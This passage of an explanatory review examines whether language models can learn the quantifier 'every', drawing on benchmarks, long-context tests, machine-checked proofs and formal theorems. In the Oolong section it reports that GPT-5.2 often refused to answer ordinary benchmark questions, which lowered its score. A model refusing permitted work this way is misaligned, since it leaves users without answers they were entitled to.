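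The models had to answer "yes" or "no" without showing any work. Their accuracy fell as the statements grew from two conditions to ten. Llama 3.1 405B went from 100% to 72.7%, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o went from 99.5% to 70.8%.

The researchers then rewrote such statements with a negated "for all". For example, "there are sets A, B and C such that B is in A and A is in C" becomes "there is a set A for which it is not true that, for all B and C, B is outside A or A is outside C". The two sentences are logically equivalent, but accuracy dropped to near chance. None of the 26 model versions scored above 63% at any size, even with only two conditions.

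This is the strongest evidence here that some language models reason badly with "every", but it is weak evidence for the proof because the models failed on very short statements and the rewriting added "not" and "or" along with "for all". The models date from early 2025 or before, and they weren't allowed to write out their work, which made the task harder. Ibragimov and colleagues used these tests to measure how accuracy changes with complexity, and they didn't examine how the models had learned quantifiers.

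Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether language models make the same reasoning mistakes as people. They used a psychological theory that people consider several possibilities and drop some too early when they get new information. For example, we are told that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Then we learn that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, but in earlier research about 60% of people thought it did.

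The researchers generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts that people will commit a fallacy, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted human fallacies (a rank correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises significantly reduced fallacies for many models, although the order makes no logical difference.

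These are errors of entailment, and some of the problems include "all". But Richardson and colleagues limited the problems to properties of single things, such as "is red", and excluded relations such as "is taller than". In this kind of logic, checking situations up to a fixed size settles every entailment. With three properties, eight objects are enough. The errors therefore can't come from having to check infinitely many situations. People also make the same mistakes, so making them doesn't by itself show that a reasoner lacks the concept of "every".

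### Long lists

Testing the predicted length limit directly would mean asking a model whether every item in a list has some property, then making the list longer. The nearest large test is the *Oolong* benchmark (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025). Half of it joins many short texts, such as text messages or news items, into one long input. The model must classify each text, for example as spam or not spam, and then answer questions about the whole collection, such as which category is most common. An input of 8,000 tokens holds well over a hundred text messages, and one of 128,000 holds about two thousand.

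Scores fell steadily as the inputs grew. The table gives scores out of 100 for four models, with partial credit for numerical answers that were nearly right.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

To check whether the models were simply misreading individual texts, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct category of every text. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the relevant texts and combining them. The models in the *SSA* experiments had the same kind of problem, as they could classify each number but couldn't combine the results.

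Some of the decline occurred because models left questions unanswered. GPT-5.2 scored below the older GPT-5 mainly because it often refused to answer. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. At the same length, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output allowance while reasoning on 45% of questions and returned no answer. At 512,000 tokens, this happened on only 12%, and its score rose slightly. A fixed limit on what a model has learned would not produce that rise.

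Counting is also harder than checking "every". To reject "every message is spam", a model needs to find only one exception, while a mistake on any item can throw off an exact count. So the *Oolong* scores probably understate how well these models would do on "every". The study also predates the current flagship models, and more recent models do well on long documents. Kimi K3 has the top listed score, 88.7%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which uses documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. But its questions ask models to extract and combine information, which may not require checking every item.

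Results of this kind could not easily refute the predicted limit. Because we have no way to calculate a model's limit, success at one length does not rule out failure at a greater length. Failure is not strong support for the limit either, because refusals, caps on output length and poorly distributed attention can also cause it.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs give a more direct test of reasoning about infinite domains. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, followed the next day.

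In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. This proof also passed verification in the proof checker Lean. The conjecture is that, for high-dimensional shapes with flat sides, some polynomial formula limits how many edges one must follow to get from any corner to any other. To disprove it, one must show that for every such formula there is a shape that exceeds the limit. There are infinitely many formulas, so checking examples one at a time could never be enough. The statement to be proved has the same "for every … there is …" form as the conversational goals that Asher and colleagues consider unlearnable.

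An obvious reply is that the guarantee comes from Lean rather than the model. Lean applies fixed rules for "for all" and rejects any step that breaks them. A model that handles "every" poorly might therefore produce many bad proofs, which Lean would reject.

But Lean only rejects bad proofs, so the model still has to produce a good one. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the model chooses at random among ten options at each step, only one of which works, its chance of completing the proof is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too low for any realistic number of attempts to overcome. A successful model must choose valid and useful steps far more often than chance, including steps that involve "for all". For local smoothing, the models also had the proof before the Lean version existed, so the check confirmed an argument that was already correct.

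The reply is right about reliability. One can't tell from a finished proof how many attempts failed, and Lean guarantees only the proofs it accepts. Each proof is also finite, so these successes don't rule out a limit at some greater length. But they show that a model can reason correctly about infinitely many cases without examining an infinite string, as Gödel's theorem would lead one to expect.

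They also weaken the 2023 argument that outside tools can't make up for a model's faulty logic. Lean formally guarantees each proof it accepts from a model, as long as the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Most everyday uses of "every" have no such check. For example, Lean could verify a robot's reasoning about a list of screws, but not that the list includes every screw in the door.

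## How has the paper been received, and how does it compare with other formal limits?

Researchers outside Asher's group seem to have published very little about the paper. No rebuttal of its proof has turned up, though a wider search might find one. This lack of response is only weak evidence that other researchers accept the proof.

*Assessing the Strengths and Weaknesses of Large Language Models* (Lappin, 2023) appeared four months after the Toronto conference and sorts arguments against language models into weak and strong ones. It doesn't discuss the 2023 proof, though it would have been a natural place to do so, but it does report two findings that Asher and his co-authors would expect. Lappin counts unreliable inference among the strong criticisms, because swapping a few words can reduce a model's accuracy almost to chance. BERT also kept scoring well on inference tests when researchers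 trained and tested it on nonsense sentence pairs, so it was probably relying on surface patterns.

Other evidence in the survey counts against their remedy of building linguistic structure into the model. Lappin reports that when several groups built sentence structure into older networks, results generally did not improve significantly and in one case got worse. The evidence for transformers was unclear. However, these experiments added grammatical structure rather than a restricted set of meanings for "every".

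One outside work, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), cites the paper for a different claim, that even learnable functions can require impractically many examples. Asher and colleagues claim that no amount of string prediction would be enough. Mohsin and colleagues' theorem on this point concerns unrelated yes-or-no facts, which a learner has to memorise one by one. "Every object is blue" is the opposite case, since one short rule covers every list.

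### Later work by Asher's group

In later papers, the group looks for more specific causes of error. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, study the word "not". They call an error a strong hallucination if the model gives a claim a probability far from any that a logically consistent reasoner could give it. Such a reasoner's probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, but a language model spreads its probability over all possible strings, so its probabilities for the two add up to less than 1. Asher and Bhar conclude that such models must strongly hallucinate.

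This argument has the same weakness as the 2023 definition of learning, because it equates the probability of saying a sentence with the probability that it is true. Suppose a careful speaker opens 1% of conversations with "It is raining" and 2% with "It is not raining". The two add up to only 3% because the speaker usually opens with something else, and the speaker has made no logical mistake.

A second result concerns chains of reasoning. Asher and Bhar infer that because the probability of a whole chain falls with each step, an irrelevant step must eventually become more likely than the valid one. This doesn't follow, because the chain's probability can fall while each valid step remains the most likely. If every valid step has a probability of 99%, a chain of 100 steps has a probability of about 37%, but the next valid step still has a probability of 99%. At that rate, a model that picks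 steps at random according to their probabilities would eventually make a mistake, but one that always picks the most likely step would not.

Their correction is more convincing than the proof. It computes the probability of a negated sentence as 1 minus the probability of the original. If a model gives Paris 80%, Toulouse 15% and Marseille 5% as the capital of France, the correction gives "the capital of France is not …" 20%, 85% and 95% for the same cities. These add up to 200%, so they can't be next-word probabilities, but they make sense as probabilities that each sentence is true.

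Asher and Bhar tested the correction on 51 pairs of fill-in-the-blank prompts, one with "not" and one without. RoBERTa-large gave the same answer to both prompts in 32 pairs, and in 10 after extra training on question answering. With the correction it never repeated an answer within a pair, but the method guarantees this by reversing the order of the model's top five answers. A better test asked Llama 2 7B whether one sentence followed from another when one or both contained "not". Accuracy rose from 71% to 80% on one dataset and from 43% to 72% on another. The introduction gives the larger improvement as 91%, but the relative gain is about 67%. The researchers first had to separate the part of each sentence that "not" applied to from the rest. They sketch an extension to "every" but don't test it.

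Naim and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. They don't cite the 2023 paper, but they also ask whether a model has learned a general rule. Their transformers were given several points on a line and had to predict the line's height at a new position. Two points determine a line, so least squares, a standard statistical method, always gives the exact answer.

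The model was trained on lines whose two coefficients lay between −1 and 1, and its average squared error on similar lines was 0.000009. When the researchers drew coefficients from a range ten times as wide, the error rose to 27. The heights were also larger, but the model did only moderately better than always answering zero, which would give an error of about 44.

Part of the explanation is that a transformer's final rescaling step gives its last internal vector a fixed size. This caps any number computed from that vector, while most lines have no maximum height. But models trained without the rescaling step did no better on the wider range, with an error of 36. Attention also narrowed to very few examples as the new position moved outside the training range, but spreading it out didn't solve the problem either.

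The group has moved from claiming a limit on all string predictors to describing faults in particular parts of a model. Some repairs have helped, including the correction for "not" and the SSA replacement for softmax, but none of the main changes Naim and colleagues tried restored accuracy on unfamiliar lines. The cap on outputs is also weak evidence about how models handle "every", because a yes-or-no answer doesn't require a large number.

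### Computing and identifying a rule

Some of the best-known limits on transformers concern what they can compute, however they are trained. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Checking that every object in a list is blue is one of the easiest such problems. Evaluating a deeply nested formula of "and", "or" and "not" is probably too hard, though this depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that writing out intermediate steps removes much of the limit. With enough steps, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

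These results don't conflict with the 2023 paper, which accepts that a transformer can represent "every" and argues only that it won't learn to do so from training on strings.

E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem on learning a language from examples is closer to Asher's claimed limits. Gold's learner sees valid strings one after another, is never told which strings are invalid, and has to settle on the right language eventually. No learner can do this for every candidate language if the candidates are "all-blue lists of any length" and, for each n, "all-blue lists of at most n objects". A learner that guesses "any length" will never see a counterexample if the true limit is five. A learner that always guesses the longest length seen so far will never settle if there is no limit.

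The competing hypotheses in the 2023 paper, such as "the first four objects are blue", accept more strings than "every object is blue", so a learner can tell them apart by guessing "every" until it sees a counterexample. The learner in the 2023 setting must also judge whether a list fits, so its training could include labelled invalid lists, which Gold's learner doesn't get. Gold's theorem therefore doesn't establish the 2023 result.

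Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that producing valid strings is much easier than identifying the language they come from. For any countable list of infinite candidate languages, some procedure eventually produces only new, valid strings, even if it never identifies the true language. In the 2023 example, a program could write longer and longer all-blue lists, which fit both "every object is blue" and all the "first n" rules. Every list would be valid, but the output wouldn't show whether the program could reject a list with one red object, and for the same reason fluent writing is weak evidence of understanding "every".

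### Unavoidable errors

Mohsin and colleagues also present theorems that every language model must sometimes give false answers. They prove the simplest by diagonalisation, in which they number all possible models and questions, then define the "correct" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once.

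They extend this to infinitely many errors per model, but their printed proof fails. It is meant to return to each model repeatedly, choosing the model by the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model comes up only once. Going through the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on would fix the proof.

The theorem doesn't apply to "every", because it defines the correct answers specifically to make the models on its list wrong. The correct answer to "Is everything blue?" doesn't depend on any model, and a few lines of code can find it for any finite list of objects. A model could also avoid false answers by declining to answer, although it would be less useful.

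Another of their theorems is more relevant to entailment. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues point out that a model that always answers this question must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of corrections would produce the program that Turing proved impossible. The same reasoning applies to entailment in first-order logic, which Turing and Alonzo Church also showed to be undecidable. In this sense, no language model can fully master entailment. But this limit applies to every computer program and has nothing to do with learning from strings.

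### Meaning from text alone

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to the world and to speakers' intentions. They imagined an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable between two people. It learns which messages tend to follow which, but it never sees the things the people are talking about. Lappin counts this among the weak arguments. Word patterns carry a good deal of information about meaning, and developers can also train models on images.

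Asher and colleagues say their argument goes further than the octopus argument. They agree that reference to the world matters for many words, but they think the meaning of a word like "every" lies mainly in its entailments. Strings can represent those entailments, as they do in the toy language. Unlike the octopus, which lacks access to the world, their learner has all the information it needs in the strings, yet they argue that it still fails.

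Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, formalise the point about missing information by asking how often a system could recover what a speaker meant from the utterance alone. If an utterance has two equally likely meanings and only the setting distinguishes them, no system can be right more than half the time, however much text it has learned from. They prove a general version of this limit, based on how much uncertainty about the meaning remains once the words are known.

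One of their tests used about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers often leave out pronouns, and about a fifth of the lines were missing one. The estimated maximum accuracy for naming the intended pronoun was about 93%. A baseline that used the pronoun when it appeared and guessed "I" otherwise was right 85% of the time, and none of the six models tested did much better.

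This limit is well supported, but it applies only when the words leave out information. A complete list of objects and their colours leaves nothing out, so the theorems do not limit how well a model can judge whether every object is blue. The setting, as the theorems define it, also includes earlier conversation, so a model that reads a long prompt has some of the information the theorems assume is missing.

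### Extracting entailment from an ideal model

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) contains the result most directly opposed to the 2023 paper. It proves that, under certain assumptions, which sentences entail which others can be determined from the probabilities of texts.

The idea is that people tend not to say what they have already implied. After "I have two cats", the sentence "I have a cat" adds no information. A model that predicts text perfectly has to reproduce this habit.

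The simplest version of the theorem assumes speakers who choose at random among true sentences. Suppose John has either one cat or two, with equal probability, and the speaker's options are "John has a cat", "John has two cats" and stopping. If John has one cat, the speaker can only say "John has a cat" or stop, and chooses each with probability 1/2. If he has two cats, the speaker chooses each of the three options with probability 1/3.

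The text "John has two cats. John has a cat" then has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/18. Saying "John has two cats" twice has the same probability, because "a cat" is true whenever "two cats" is. "John has a cat. John has two cats" also has a probability of 1/18, but saying "John has a cat" twice has a probability of 13/72, because the speaker can also do that when John has only one cat. In general, x entails y exactly when a speaker of this kind is as likely to say x and then y as to say x twice.

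Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes speakers who follow principles described by the philosopher Paul Grice, giving as much new information as they can at the lowest cost in words. If p is the probability of a text and $ marks its end, x entails y when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

Each side compares saying y with stopping. On the right, y has just been said, so saying it again adds nothing. If the two sides are equal, y adds nothing after x either. The length of y affects both sides equally, so it cancels out.

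The proof assumes a finite set of sentences, listeners who take in everything they hear, and a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly. Merrill and colleagues doubted that real models would learn them accurately enough. The formula uses the probability of saying the same sentence twice, which is rare in real text, so a model can estimate it badly and still predict ordinary text well. However, a simple model trained on up to 10 million texts in a toy language with seven utterances separated entailed pairs from others better than chance.

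In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the theorem on natural language, using several standard collections of sentence pairs and models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They note that an erratum to the 2022 paper qualifies its result. The equation can also hold when the second sentence nearly contradicts the first, so the test may wrongly find entailment in some rare pairs.

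The probabilities did carry information about entailment, but entailed sentences tended to be more likely than the theory predicted, so the test mostly worked only after the researchers reversed its sign. The reversed test beat chance on all the general collections, and models that predicted text better generally did better on it. Results also improved as one model was trained. The reversed test worked for sentences with "all" and "some" too, but the original test worked better for "and" and "or".

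The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In books, news, reviews and other texts, between about 1 in 400 and 1 in 50 sentences followed from the five before them. On the researchers' assumptions, a speaker who avoided redundancy would produce at most about 1 such sentence in 22,000. Many of the redundant sentences in the texts repeated a point for emphasis, and others summed up or drew a conclusion. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a theory of how people explain things might account for the reversal, but they don't yet have a complete one.

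The test therefore supports the general idea better than it supports the theorem. These models learned something related to entailment from next-word prediction, but the researchers needed labelled examples to find out which way to read it. Some of the signal may also come from shared words and topics, since entailed sentences often repeat words and the study's baseline controlled only for length.

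The theorem by Merrill and colleagues and the 2023 result by Asher and colleagues can both be true. Merrill and colleagues show what follows if a model has learned the distribution of text perfectly, while Asher and colleagues deny that a model can learn what it needs from finite training. The theorem also covers only a finite set of sentences, whereas the 2023 argument depends on strings of unlimited length.

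The theorem weakens Proposition 3, which depends on a fixed threshold. The 2022 formula compares ratios, so even very unlikely strings can carry exact information about entailment.

The two papers are closer on how much data is needed. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text a learner would need if it simply counted how often each text occurred. For four-word sentences, about 10 billion sentences would be enough, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, and ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as much text as GPT-3 had. So however much training data such a learner has, there is a sentence length beyond which it can't judge entailment reliably, much like the ceiling that Asher and his co-authors describe. But this learner treats every unseen text as a separate case, so the ceiling need not apply to a model that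 can use what it learned from short sentences to judge longer ones.
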